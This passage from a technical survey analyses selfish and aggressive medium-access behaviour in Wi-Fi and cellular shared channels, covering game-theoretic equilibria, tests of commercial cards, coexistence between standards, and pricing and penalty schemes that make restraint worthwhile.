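which is 0.061 for W = 32, 0.18 for W = 10 and 1 for W = 1. The odds of transmitting, q/(1 − q), come to 2/(W − 1). Since senders share the successful slots in proportion to their odds, a station with a fixed window of 5 delivers 31/4, or nearly eight, times as much as one with a fixed window of 32.

### One cheater among twenty stations

Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues (2005), in *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*, simulated 20 stations within range of one another on a 2 Mbit/s channel. Each always had a 1,050-byte packet waiting. Nineteen followed the standard, and one cheated by using a fixed window. The smaller this window was, the more the cheater delivered and the less the others did.

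The simulations agreed well with a model based on one that Giuseppe Bianchi published in 2000, in which station i's throughput is

rᵢ = PᵢL/(P_S T_S + P_C T_C + P₀σ).

Here Pᵢ is the probability that station i alone transmits in a slot, and L is the packet length. P_S, P_C and P₀ are the probabilities that the slot contains a success, a collision or nothing, and T_S, T_C and σ are the corresponding durations. Unlike the slots of ALOHA, these differ enormously in length. On this channel a collision wastes about 4.6 milliseconds, as long as 230 idle slots. With 802.11b timings, the model gives roughly these throughputs in Mbit/s:

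| Cheater's window | Cheater | Each of the other 19 |
|---|---|---|
| No cheater | – | 0.067 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0 |

A cheater with a window of 30, close to the standard starting value, still gets more than two and a half times as much as any other station, simply because it doesn't double its window after collisions. The obedient stations also transmit less when a cheater is present. When the cheater's window is 5, each of their transmissions has a 51% chance of colliding, up from 40% without a cheater, so they double their windows more often and their average access probability falls from 0.026 to 0.017.

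### Ten cheaters and the window that suits them best

Čagalj and colleagues next made ten of the 20 stations cheat with a common window. The cheaters did best at about W = 30. The same model gives these totals in Mbit/s:

| Cheaters' common window | Ten cheaters together | Ten obedient stations together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
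| 100 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

In a 1,000-second simulation, a penalty scheme brought all ten cheaters to a window of 30. Each cheater delivered about 11,500 bytes per second, and each obedient station about 2,300. With seven cheaters, the best common window was 20.

These windows are best for the cheaters but not for the network. At W = 30, each cheater delivers 0.098 Mbit/s, compared with 0.067 if everyone obeyed the standard, while each obedient station drops to 0.021. If all 20 stations used the same fixed window, the best value in the model would be about 430, which would give each station 0.080. Ten cheaters have no reason to choose a window that large, because the obedient stations would take much of the capacity they left free.

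### Monopoly or collapse

To find the Nash equilibria, Čagalj and colleagues left out the obedient stations and let every cheater choose its own window, W. A station with W = 1 transmits as soon as the fixed quiet period ends, so the game has the same kinds of equilibria as Park and van der Schaar's game with free transmission. In equilibrium, at least one cheater must choose W = 1, because if all the windows were above 1, any cheater could gain by reducing its own.

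At equilibrium there is either a monopoly, with exactly one cheater at W = 1, or a collapse, with two or more. If C cheaters can each choose any window from 1 to W_max, the number of equilibria is

W_max^C − (W_max − 1)^C.

For two cheaters and a maximum of 1,024, this gives 2,047 equilibria, and 2,046 of them are monopolies. Čagalj and colleagues still expect the collapse, because each cheater wants as much of the channel as it can get. Like Park and van der Schaar's argument, this reasoning only breaks a tie between equal payoffs.

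The collapse also depends on stations being able to choose W = 1. In *IEEE 802.11 LAN Capacity*, Konorski (2008) simulated a 54 Mbit/s network in which selfish stations used a fixed window of 2. With ten stations, their shares of the channel's data rate were as follows.

| Selfish stations | Each selfish station | Each obedient station |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.3% |
| 1 | 68.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 18.3% | 0 |
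| 3 | 11.2% | 0 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3% | – |

A station gains by becoming selfish no matter how many others already are, but when all ten are selfish, each gets less than half of what it would get if all ten obeyed the protocol. If stations cannot choose W = 1, the only equilibrium is for all of them to choose W = 2, and the game is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

Ten stations with a window of 2 still use 23% of the channel's data rate, whereas the formula q = 2/(W + 1) predicts one success in about 3,000 slots. The formula treats the stations' transmissions as independent, but the freezing rule separates stations that transmit again from those that wait. After a ten-way collision, each station draws 0 or 1. About five draw 0 and transmit again at once, while the rest can't count down until a slot is idle. The colliding group roughly halves with each collision, and often a single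 station is left transmitting alone, so even this minimal random wait prevents a complete collapse.

### Patient stations that copy the smallest window

Chen and Leneutre (2007), in *Selfishness, Not Always A Nightmare*, reached a more hopeful conclusion for stations that play repeatedly. Each station chooses its starting window for a ten-second stage, still doubles it after collisions, and loses a little utility with every attempt. Before the next stage, it observes every station's window and adopts the smallest, a strategy they call tit-for-tat.

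A station that cuts its window gains for only one stage, because the others then match it and collisions increase. Any common window is therefore an equilibrium if it lies between the smallest that still gives a positive payoff and the one that maximises everyone's payoff. If the common window is larger than the payoff-maximising one, a station gains by cutting its own, because the others follow and all of them do better.

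| Stations | Best starting window | Best window with short requests first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | 22 |
| 20 | 336 | 48 |
| 50 | 879 | 116 |

The right-hand column is for stations that send a short request before each packet, so a collision wastes only the request. In simulations, the average window that maximised the stations' own payoffs was within a few per cent of these values.

Chen and Leneutre attribute the difference from Čagalj and colleagues to patience. The cheaters in the one-shot game choose windows for immediate gain, whereas these stations value a payoff one stage later at δ = 0.9999 times a payoff now. Suppose one of 20 stations could take the whole channel for a single stage, after which the others copied it and everyone got nothing. It would collect 20 equal shares at once and lose one share in every later stage, so it would gain only if δ were below 0.95. At ten seconds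 per stage, a station must care about roughly the next 200 seconds to be deterred, and a user who leaves after a two-minute download does not look that far ahead.

Small cuts to the contention window are harder to deter than drastic ones. Near the best common window, the group loses almost nothing if every station makes a small cut, while the station that moves first gains immediately. With δ so close to 1, a station has very little incentive to make such a cut, but the incentive grows as stations become less patient. Chen and Leneutre accept that a sufficiently short-sighted station can ruin the network.

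Patience alone does not secure the good outcome, though; in the repeated game studied by Čagalj and colleagues, it also took a penalty. In Chen and Leneutre's game, stations penalize one another by copying the smallest window, which works only if they can measure each other's windows. Konorski instead assumes that a station cannot reliably tell which frames come from the same sender unless they are addressed to it. Copying the minimum also gives stations no way to raise their windows again, so one malicious or faulty station can drive down everyone's window. Chen and Leneutre offer a more tolerant version that averages over several stages and ignores small differences.

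The copying spreads even between stations that can't hear each other. In a simulation of 100 moving stations in a square kilometre, each with a range of 250 metres, the smallest locally best window was 26. When every station used that window, each got at least 96% of the highest payoff it could get from any common window, and the total payoff was 3% below its maximum.

### Slow rates and long packets

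A station can also take more than its share by sending longer packets, without changing its waiting times. The basic Wi-Fi rule gives competing stations about the same number of transmissions, whatever their length. If two stations transmit without losses at the same data rate, and one sends 1,500-byte packets while the other sends 500-byte packets, the first delivers three quarters of the data, ignoring overheads.

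Data rates create a less obvious incentive. A slower transmission survives a poor link better but takes longer. *The 802.11 MAC Protocol Leads to Inefficient Equilibria*, a 2005 conference paper by Tan and Guttag that reappeared online in 2026, gives an example with two stations that can send at an effective 3.2 or 1.6 Mbit/s. The first loses 40% of its packets at the fast rate and 5% at the slow one. The second loses none at either rate. Each table cell gives the first station's throughput, then the second's, in Mbit/s.

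| | Second station fast | Second station slow |
|---|---|---|
| First station fast | 0.96, 1.60 | 0.63, 1.07 |
| First station slow | 1.02, 1.06 | 0.76, 0.80 |

If it had the channel to itself, the first station would choose the fast rate, which delivers 1.92 Mbit/s against 1.52. In competition it does better at the slow rate, because each of its packets then takes twice as long and its share of the busy time rises from a half to two thirds. The second station always prefers the fast rate. At the only equilibrium the first station gains 6%, the second loses a third, and the total falls from 2.56 to 2.08 Mbit/s. (Tan and Guttag print 2.76 for the first total, an error in addition.)

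In a more realistic simulation, with a varying radio link and ordinary internet traffic, a station 130 metres from its receiver got 11% more throughput by sending at 2 Mbit/s than by adapting its rate, which mostly meant sending at 5.5 Mbit/s. The other station lost 53% of its throughput, and total throughput fell by 34%.

Repeating the game does not help the stations here, because Tan and Guttag assume a known number of rounds. In the last round, neither station can influence later play, so each plays the one-round equilibrium. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. In Chen and Leneutre's model, however, the stations never know which stage is the last.

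As a remedy, Tan and Guttag favour dividing up time on the channel instead of transmissions. If each station that wins the channel gets a fixed period and uses all of it, sending slowly gains it no extra time, so it chooses the rate it would use alone. The benefit disappears if a station must stop after its first lost packet, because the station with the poor link can then keep the channel longer by sending slowly. In a similar example, total throughput drops from 2.75 to 2.37 Mbit/s.

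### Do commercial cards obey the rule?

Tan and Guttag thought manufacturers would not change the waiting rule for fear of losing their Wi-Fi certification. Two years later, *Experimental assessment of the backoff behavior of commercial IEEE 802.11b network cards* (Bianchi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2007) reported tests of six cards from well-known vendors, none of which behaved exactly as the standard specified. The researchers built a programmable card to time the gaps between successive packets, about 2,000 for each product, and used these gaps to determine the contention window.

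A card with a Ralink chip left gaps of only eight evenly spaced lengths between transmissions, which means it used a window of 8 instead of the standard 32. Alone on the channel, it delivered 7.0 Mbit/s, while a card that followed the standard should reach 6.1 Mbit/s. When it shared the channel with an Atheros card that used the standard window, it got about four times that card's throughput. The odds formula predicts a ratio of 31/7, or about 4.4, for fixed windows of these sizes.

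Other cards departed from the standard in different ways. One with a Broadcom chip used a window of 16 under Linux, but under Windows slow software delayed nearly every packet. A Realtek card also used a window of 8 when alone but shared the channel about evenly with the Atheros card, perhaps because its driver switches between settings. A card with a Prism II chip skipped the random wait after another station's packet over 20% of the time.

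Some of these faults look like poor engineering, but Bianchi and colleagues suspect that manufacturers may have shortened the windows to gain an advantage over competitors. They point out that certification did not test for this. They also note that the cards in their tests always had packets waiting, which is rare in ordinary use. The results show that products with unequal windows reached the market and that the predicted unfairness is real, but tests of two competing cards can't show how a crowded network of cheaters would behave.

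Čagalj and colleagues expected programmable adapters to make it easy for owners to cheat. But Tinnirello, Garlisi and colleagues (2016), in *MAC design on real 802.11 devices*, explain that cards carry out the waiting procedure in hardware or built-in software, which outsiders cannot freely change.

The standard itself now allows unequal windows. *Kom8ndor* (2026), which presents a simulator for future Wi-Fi, describes today's baseline as having separate window limits for voice, video, ordinary and background traffic. A device can therefore compete more aggressively within the rules by treating its traffic as urgent. Wi-Fi 7 can use several channels at once, but *Cross-Layer Traffic Allocation and Contention Window Optimization for Wi-Fi 7 MLO* (2026) describes the same countdown and doubling on each.

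### Delivery gaps in deployed networks

The best evidence here from networks in daily use concerns stations that are not trying to cheat. For *BLADE*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected data for a year from 200 commercial access points in the homes of volunteers who used a Chinese cloud-gaming service. The data cover 336 million video frames, each counted as stalled if it took more than 200 milliseconds to arrive.

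When the wired part of the route was working normally, 86% of stalled frames coincided with at least one 200-millisecond interval in which the access point delivered no packet at all. The transmissions themselves never took more than 7.5 milliseconds. These gaps were 74.5 times as likely when other transmitters occupied over 80% of the time as when they occupied under 20%. Stalls also became more common as the number of nearby access points grew:

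| Access points nearby | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 0.17% |
| 6 | 0.42% |
| 8 or more | 1.34% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the gaps to the doubling rule. A station that has just collided draws a longer wait, and stations with shorter waits repeatedly interrupt its countdown. Stall rates were similar in December 2022 and December 2024, so two years of newer equipment made little difference.

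The standard rule is too aggressive on a crowded channel. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, the share of slots in which at least one station transmits rises to about 35% as more stations compete, while throughput would be highest near 10%. Some of the lost throughput that looks like the result of selfishness can therefore occur even when every station follows the rule.

These gaps are much less severe than the simulated collapse. They are brief, they affect one access point while others transmit, and a user's average throughput can remain good. The complete collapse that Čagalj and colleagues predict is a theoretical result that does not appear in the card tests or the gaming data.

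### Cellular systems in the same bands

Mobile networks can also use the unlicensed bands in which Wi-Fi operates. 5G NR-U, the version of 5G designed for these bands, listens before it transmits, draws a random wait and doubles its window much as Wi-Fi does. *Coexistence analysis of Wi-Fi 6E and 5G NR-U* (Kesthiarast and Petrova, 2025) lists the remaining differences, several of which resemble forms of aggression even though both systems obey their own standards.

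- **Sensitivity.** A Wi-Fi station holds back for another Wi-Fi signal as weak as −82 dBm, but for other technologies only from −62 dBm, which is a hundred times stronger. NR-U uses −62 dBm for everything. Each system can therefore talk over signals from the other that a Wi-Fi station would respect if they came from Wi-Fi.
- **Holding time.** An NR-U base station may keep the channel for up to 8 milliseconds with ordinary traffic, and a Wi-Fi access point for about 5.5. If both win equally often and use their full time, NR-U gets 59% of it. This is Tan and Guttag's problem again, written into two standards.
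- **Reaction to losses.** NR-U returns to its smallest window if at least 10% of the receiver's reports on blocks of data are positive, so it can lose most of a transmission without backing off.
- **Reserving the channel.** NR-U transmissions start at fixed times. A base station that finishes its countdown early can send a reservation signal to keep Wi-Fi off the channel until its own slot begins. *QoS-Aware State-Augmented Learnable Framework for 5G NR-U/Wi-Fi Coexistence* (2025) assumes the same practice at 5 GHz.

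Kesthiarast and Petrova simulated ten Wi-Fi access points and up to 30 NR-U base stations in a building with 20 apartments. The choice of sensitivity threshold affected fairness more than the holding time alone did, according to the summary in *Coexistence of 5G NR and Wi-Fi 6E/7 at 6 GHz* (Zitouni, Serghiou and colleagues, 2026). Newer Wi-Fi devices also have to share channels with older ones. *Modeling and Analysis of Coexistence Between MLO NSTR-based Wi-Fi 7 and Legacy Wi-Fi* (2025) studies that case with a mathematical model and leaves better sharing mechanisms to future work.

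Zitouni and colleagues measured how a Wi-Fi device that transmits without listening first affects 5G. They fed a commercial access point's signal by cable into a working 5G test system, bypassing the listening step. Interference below −75 dBm had no measurable effect. A phone-side receiver receiving 85 Mbit/s lost about 10% of its throughput when the interference reached −70 dBm, 25% at −65 dBm and half at −60 dBm, and by −40 dBm the link was unusable. At 60 Mbit/s, where the signal carries more error protection, the loss at −60 dBm was under 9%.

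They calculate that a very-low-power Wi-Fi device could do this damage from up to 112 metres away, but that a device that listens before transmitting would detect the base station from at least 545 metres and stay silent. That margin applies to a single device that is near a powerful outdoor base station and listens as the standard requires. However, Zitouni and colleagues write that nobody has yet characterised how real listening mechanisms behave under controlled interference on a shared channel.

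## What restraint by some senders can and cannot restore

Devices that follow the rules often share a channel with devices that break them or follow different rules. The rule-following devices usually can't change how aggressive senders behave, but they can transmit less themselves. How much this helps depends on how many aggressive senders there are and how they react. The restraint considered here is unconditional, meaning that senders don't withdraw it to punish others.

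### Falling silent beside senders that never change

On a collision channel, let k aggressive senders each transmit with probability q, and let everyone else stay silent. The total throughput is

kq(1 − q)^(k−1).

| Aggressive senders | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 0.375 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
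| 5 | 0.410 | 0.156 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.268 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

A channel shared by many equal senders can carry at most 0.368 packets per slot. If one to three aggressive senders transmit with q = 0.5 and all the others stay silent, the channel carries more than that. With ten aggressive senders, it carries almost nothing, however many others hold back.

When the less aggressive senders stop transmitting, the aggressive senders get all the throughput this restores. When four of the ten senders in the earlier example transmit with probability 0.5 and six with probability 0.1, the channel carries 0.155 packets per slot. If the six stop transmitting, the total rises to 0.25. Each aggressive sender then delivers 0.0625 packets per slot instead of 0.033, and the six lose the small amount of throughput they had.

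Careful senders can raise total throughput by transmitting occasionally instead of staying silent, as long as the other senders' odds of transmitting add up to less than 1. If two others each transmit with probability 0.2, their combined odds are 0.5, and a large crowd of careful senders can raise the total from 0.32 to 0.388 by adding a load of 0.5. When k others each transmit with probability q, the best load for such a crowd is 1 − kq/(1 − q), or zero if this is negative.

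### How much the conservative senders can still carry

A conservative sender's packet gets through only if no other conservative sender transmits and all k aggressive senders are silent. The aggressive senders are all silent with probability (1 − q)^k, so each one multiplies the conservative group's throughput by 1 − q. This factor doesn't depend on the group's own access probabilities, so the probabilities that were best for the group before the aggressive senders arrived are still best.

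The same factor limits the traffic that the group can handle. If each of n waiting senders transmits with probability 1/n, a channel without aggressive senders can sustain up to 1/e arrivals per slot. Beside k aggressive senders, the backlog is therefore stable if the arrival rate λ satisfies

λ < (1 − q)^k/e.

With q = 0.5, the limit is 0.184 packets per slot with one aggressive sender, 0.092 with two and 0.023 with four. If 0.3 packets arrive per slot, a single aggressive sender makes the backlog unstable once its access probability exceeds 0.185. At a probability of 0.5, the backlog grows by about 116 packets every thousand slots, even though every conservative sender uses the best possible rule.

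Real senders have to estimate the backlog. Rivest's method raises the estimate after every collision, so collisions with an aggressive sender make the backlog look larger than it is. If one aggressive sender transmits with probability 0.5 in each slot, the conservative senders end up with a load of about 0.74 instead of 1. This only slightly lowers the arrival rate they can sustain, to about 0.176 per slot.

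Restraint can reduce a group's throughput much more if its members act on the result of their last attempt. Ma and colleagues considered a group whose members keep transmitting after a success and rarely retry after a failure. They proved that an outsider transmitting at random in a share σ of the slots reduces the group's throughput to less than 1 − σ times what it was. Collisions with the outsider end the group's runs of successful packets, and the group then takes a long time to start another.

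Their formulas show how large the loss can be for ten senders that each hold the channel for about eight slots at a time. The right-hand column covers ten senders without memory, for comparison.

| Outsider's access probability | Ten senders with memory | Ten senders without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.508 | 0.387 |
| 0.1 | 0.353 | 0.349 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.194 |

An outsider that transmits in only a tenth of the slots reduces the throughput of the group with memory by 30%. If the outsider transmits in half the slots, the group delivers about half as much as senders without memory would. The group can remedy this by holding back less after a failure. If its ten senders raise their retry probability from 0.015 to 0.08, they deliver 0.198 packets per slot beside the same outsider.

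### When aggressive senders take up the room

Selfish senders adjust their access probabilities when the channel becomes quieter. In one example, a very large population has two groups of senders, and every failed transmission carries a penalty. The first group breaks even at a success probability of 0.1 and the second at 0.5. No single sender noticeably affects the load G, so every transmission succeeds with probability close to e^(−G).

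Members of the first group add transmissions until the probability that a packet succeeds falls to 0.1, at a load of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Members of the second group would transmit only if the load were below −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a load of 2.30, nine out of ten of their packets would fail, so they do better to stay silent.

Suppose the second group initially transmits anyway, perhaps because its equipment follows a fixed rule, and contributes 0.80 to a total load of 2.30. The table shows what happens when the group withdraws.

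| | First group's load | Second group's load | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups transmit | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.230 |
| Second group withdraws, first doesn't react | 1.50 | 0 | 0.335 |
| Second group withdraws, first reacts | 2.30 | 0 | 0.230 |

If the first group keeps its load fixed, the withdrawal raises total throughput by 45%. If it reacts, the gain disappears, and two thirds of the slots still contain collisions. The first group delivers more packets than before, but its payoff is still zero. Only the senders that withdrew benefit, because they no longer lose payoff on packets that nearly always fail.

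Under the equilibrium conditions of Inaltekin and colleagues, at most one member of the second group can keep transmitting, as in the earlier example of a crowd and one sender with a higher failure cost. That sender has to transmit in 80% of the slots and then delivers 0.4 packets per slot, while the entire first group delivers 0.07.

Senders that want a fixed throughput and no more react in the opposite way, transmitting less often when another sender holds back. If three equal senders each want 0.14 packets per slot, they can get it with an access probability of 0.247. When one of them stops transmitting, the other two have fewer collisions and need an access probability of only 0.168.

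### When holding back is the selfish choice

The second group withdraws out of self-interest. The same can happen between two identical senders if one is aggressive enough. Ma and colleagues studied this case for two senders that can each transmit in more than two thirds of the slots. Each chooses between an aggressive setting and a mild one without knowing the other's choice. An aggressive sender retransmits immediately after every collision and pauses only after a success, while a mild sender backs off. The table gives the throughput of the sender whose choice is on the left.

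| | Other sender mild | Other sender aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.25 | 0.1233 |
| Aggressive | 0.3595 | 0 |

Two aggressive senders deliver nothing, because after their first collision they both retransmit in every slot and collide forever. A sender therefore does better to be mild against an aggressive sender, delivering 0.1233, and aggressive against a mild one. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, each pairing one aggressive sender with one mild one.

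With smaller budgets, the senders face a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive senders can still deliver packets, so aggression is always better. Restraint is the best reply only when the other sender is aggressive and a second aggressive sender would deliver no packets.

If one sender is mild and the other aggressive, they deliver a total of 0.483 packets per slot, compared with 0.5 if both are mild. But the aggressive sender gets three quarters of the total, so each would prefer the other to be the mild one. There is also an equilibrium for senders that can't settle who gives way, in which each chooses at random and is aggressive 47% of the time. Each then delivers an average of 0.190 packets per slot, and 22% of the time both are aggressive and deliver nothing. A sender can avoid this by committing to the aggressive setting first, as the leader does in Ma and colleagues' game with two moves.

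### Networks that cooperate internally

Many devices belong to a network whose operator can set their access probabilities. An operator that wants to maximise its network's throughput accounts for collisions between its own devices but ignores the harm to other networks.

Suppose two large networks with loads G₁ and G₂ share a plain collision channel. The first delivers G₁e^(−(G₁+G₂)) packets per slot, which is highest at G₁ = 1 whatever the value of G₂. With K networks, each chooses a load of 1, so the channel carries Ke^(−K) packets per slot, or 0.368 for one network, 0.271 for two, 0.149 for three and 0.0005 for ten. Cooperation inside each network therefore prevents collapse when there are two networks, but not when there are ten.

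Grokop and Tse (2008), in *Spectrum Sharing between Wireless Networks*, studied two networks spread over a wide area, where distant devices can transmit at the same time. Each transmitter sends to a receiver at distance d. N₁ and N₂ are the average numbers of each network's transmitters within distance d of a receiver, with N₁ the smaller. If a network uses access probability p, an average of Λ = Np of these transmitters are active in a slot.

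Signal power falls with distance r as r^(−α). The exponent α is 2 in empty space and usually higher among buildings. Each network also chooses its data rate. A faster packet carries more data but needs a signal at least β times as strong as the interference, which Grokop and Tse simplify to the signal from the nearest interfering transmitter. Network 1's throughput within a disc of radius d is

Λ₁ log(1 + β₁)e^(−(Λ₁+Λ₂)β₁^(2/α)).

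If β₁ is fixed, the best Λ₁ doesn't depend on Λ₂, just as on the collision channel. But a network that meets more interference can lower its data rate to make its packets more robust and then transmit more often. When both networks are dense and choose their best data rates, network 1's throughput is proportional to

Λ₁/(Λ₁ + Λ₂)^(α/2).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Λ₁ = 2Λ₂/(α − 2). If α is below 4, each network does best with more active transmitters than the other has, so both keep adding them until the sparser network is transmitting all the time. If α is above 4, each does best with fewer, and both cut back.

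The reason is that how steeply signals fade with distance determines how much a packet's success depends on nearby interference. When signals fade steeply, an interferer closer to the receiver than the sender ruins a packet, but one farther away does little harm, so a network gains by transmitting rarely and sending a lot of data when the area happens to be clear. When signals fade slowly, one more interferer changes the achievable data rate less, so the network gains by transmitting more often.

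Each pair of densities has exactly one equilibrium. In the table, the boundary for α below 4 is the limit for dense networks, and L is a threshold that depends only on α.

| Conditions | Sparser network | Denser network |
|---|---|---|
| α below 4, N₂ at most 2N₁/(α − 2) | Transmits all the time | Transmits all the time |
| α below 4, N₂ above 2N₁/(α − 2) | Transmits all the time | Limits itself to Λ₂ = 2N₁/(α − 2) |
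| α above 4, N₁ above L | Limits itself to Λ₁ = L | Limits itself to Λ₂ = L |
| α above 4, N₁ at most L | Transmits all the time | Holds back only if it is dense enough |

(Grokop and Tse's abstract has the denser network transmitting all the time and the sparser one holding back, but their theorems and proofs show the reverse.)

With α = 3, the denser network benefits from holding back if it has more than twice as many transmitters as the other. Suppose N₁ is 10 and N₂ is 30. The denser network then gets its highest throughput with about 20 active transmitters per disc, so each of its devices transmits two thirds of the time. Compared with transmitting all the time, this raises its own throughput by only 3% and the sparser network's by 54%.

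Even so, the two networks together deliver less than a third of what they could if they cooperated fully, and the loss gets worse as they become denser. If both have four times as many transmitters, their combined throughput per disc halves, whereas under full cooperation it would stay the same.

For α above 4, the loss no longer grows with density once both networks hold back. Grokop and Tse describe this equilibrium as cooperative in flavour, which overstates the cooperation at moderate values of α. With α = 5, L is 1.23, so the networks together have 2.47 active transmitters per disc, compared with 0.43 under full cooperation. They deliver 44% of the cooperative throughput, and 51% with α = 6. Two individual links do much worse if they interfere with each other as strongly as they receive their own signals. Grokop and Tse report that when the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise,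 each selfish link uses the whole band and gets only a fifth of what it would get if they split the band in half.

The results hold up when some simplifications are removed. If devices adjust their data rate to the interference in every slot, the boundaries move slightly but the pattern remains. Grokop and Tse also simulated networks of 400 and 200 transmitters, about 14 and 7 per disc, and counted interference from all of them. Each network repeatedly changed its access probability by 0.02 in whichever direction gave it more throughput. With α = 2.5, both ended up transmitting nearly all the time. With α = 3.5, only the denser one held back, and with α = 4.5, both did. When devices listened before transmitting, both networks already held back at α = 3.5.

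All of this requires devices to obey their own network. Grokop and Tse take the two networks as given and leave open whether selfish links would form them. With α = 5 and ten transmitters per disc, each device in a network should transmit in about 12% of the slots. A single device that transmitted in every slot instead would deliver about eight times as much data, while harming the other devices in both networks.

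## Prices, penalties and reciprocity that make restraint worthwhile

A network can give selfish senders a reason to hold back by charging for every attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

### A price for each transmission

Suppose N identical senders each value a delivered packet at 1 and have no other costs. If the network charges m per attempt, m becomes their break-even success probability. For the senders to settle at p = 1/N, the network has to charge

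m = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1).

This equals the highest total throughput of N equal senders, so it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as N grows. It also equals the congestion externality at p = 1/N.

Setting the price requires little information about the number of senders. At a flat price of 1/e, ten senders transmit with probability 0.105 instead of 0.1 and lose almost no throughput, while two senders deliver 0.465 packets per slot instead of 0.5. However, setting the price does require a good estimate of what a packet is worth. If packets are worth ten times the estimate, a price meant to equal 1/e gives a break-even probability of success of only 0.037, and a large population delivers 0.12 packets per slot.

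Chen and Leneutre, in *Efficient Medium Access Control Design*, derive the price for senders that also spend energy on each attempt. Their target is the highest total throughput minus energy, which takes fewer transmissions than the highest throughput alone. For ten senders with an energy cost of 0.1 per attempt, their formulas give these values per slot:

| | No price | Price of 0.370 |
|---|---|---|
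| Access probability | 0.226 | 0.080 |
| Total throughput | 0.226 | 0.378 |
| Total energy cost | 0.226 | 0.080 |
| Total fees | 0 | 0.298 |
| Left for the senders | 0 | 0 |

The price creates a benefit of 0.298 per slot, and whoever collects the fees gets all of it. The senders gain only if the collector returns the money. If the collector refunds the fees in equal shares, each sender recovers a tenth of what it pays, so the price has to rise to 0.411 to have the same effect. Refunds also give users a reason to register several identities and collect several shares.

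Charging for every attempt is difficult because a receiver often can't tell who took part in a collision. Chen and Leneutre instead propose reducing the value of each success, in this example by 79%. A network could do this by charging for delivered packets, but the method works only if transmitting already has some downside for the sender.

### Why the right price is not enough

Even at the right price, the monopolies of the one-shot game remain equilibria. Chen and Leneutre show that the senders may also never settle if each makes its best reply to the last round. If all start silent, each finds the channel free and starts transmitting in every slot. They then find no free slots, so they all fall silent again, and the cycle repeats.

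Chen and Leneutre propose three protocols for adjusting access probabilities, called aggressive, conservative and cheat-proof. A designer can tune all three to choose where the network will settle, including at the best total payoff. The aggressive and conservative protocols work only if the senders obey them. The cheat-proof protocol adds a price, based on what can be observed on the channel, that makes each prescribed adjustment a selfish sender's best reply. Somebody still has to enforce the price, because an owner who can rewrite a device's access rule can also remove a charge that exists only in its software.

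### Prices that hold queues steady

In 2011, Sarikaya, Alpcan and Ercetin, in *Resource Allocation Game for Wireless Networks with Queue Stability Constraints*, used prices to control queues. Each user wants high throughput, a queue that doesn't grow, and low fees. It minimises

−η log(CqA) + (a − CqA) + kq,

where q is its access probability, A is again the probability that all the others stay silent, C is the amount of data in a packet, a is the amount arriving per slot, η is the weight on throughput and k is the price per attempt. The user does best when k = η/q + CA. The base station wants data to leave as fast as it arrives, so that CqA = a. Combining the two conditions gives q = (η + a)/k.

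In one of their simulations, two equal users have C = 0.5 and a = 0.1, so each must deliver 0.2 packets per slot. As in the earlier example with this demand, access probabilities of 0.276 and 0.724 both work. If η is 1, the corresponding prices are 3.98 and 1.52. Both prices keep the queues steady, but the lower one leads to the higher access probability, which is wasteful.

A queue with zero drift stays steady on average, but nothing pulls it back after a random burst of arrivals. A price between the two works better. At 2.25, each user transmits half the time and delivers 0.125 units of data per slot, so the queues shrink. Sarikaya and colleagues concentrate on zero drift because a user whose queue empties leaves the game, and the base station then has to recalculate the prices. No price helps if a exceeds C/4, the most that two equal users can each deliver.

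Adjustment is also slow. The base station can work out each user's access probability from measured throughputs, but in simulations with 50 users these measurements took about 100,000 slots, or ten seconds, to settle after each change.

### Prices for scattered nodes

Nodes spread over a wide area don't all interfere equally. Hanawal, Altman and Baccelli (2011), in *Stochastic Geometry based Medium Access Games in Mobile Ad hoc Networks*, placed transmitters at random, each with a receiver a fixed distance away. A packet gets through if its signal is strong enough compared with the combined interference. Without background noise, and with the usual model of fading, the probability of success is e^(−Dp), where p is the probability that each node transmits. D rises with the density of nodes, the distance to the receiver and the signal strength the receiver requires.

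A packet succeeds with probability e^(−Dp), so a node that values throughput and pays ρ per transmission is indifferent between transmitting and staying silent when e^(−Dp) = ρ. Throughput per node, pe^(−Dp), is highest at p = 1/D, where the success probability is 1/e. The best price is therefore 1/e again for every D above 1. If D is below 1, all nodes should transmit in every slot, and any price up to e^(−D) is low enough for that.

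The nodes' payoff after fees is also zero at this price. Hanawal and colleagues calculate the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible combined payoff to the combined payoff at equilibrium, and find that it is infinite at the price that maximises throughput. Their ratio treats the fees as lost, so it is of little use for judging a network that spends or returns the money.

A single price works less well when nodes are sensitive to delay. In Hanawal and colleagues' second game, each node minimises the average wait for a successful packet plus its fees. A node then transmits more when the others do, much like a sender with a fixed demand. The best price becomes eD², so setting it requires knowing how crowded the area is. With D = 10, this price gives an equilibrium at p = 0.1 and another, unstable one at p = 0.351. If the nodes start above 0.351, each transmits more in response to the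 others until all of them transmit in every slot, despite the price.

### Taking away the excess

Where nobody can collect fees, stations can penalise one another. Without penalties, competition among the cheating Wi-Fi stations that Čagalj and colleagues studied would end with one station monopolising the channel or with the channel collapsing. Under the penalty scheme, each station measures how much data every other station delivers. If one delivers more than the rest, the others interfere with its packets until its average falls to theirs.

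Such a station ends up with only what the others get, which falls as it becomes more aggressive. In the earlier example of ten slotted ALOHA senders, the first one to raise its transmission probability from 0.1 to 0.5 would keep only 0.0215 packets per slot after the penalty, down from 0.0387. It can't gain by transmitting less than the others either, so its best choice is to match them.

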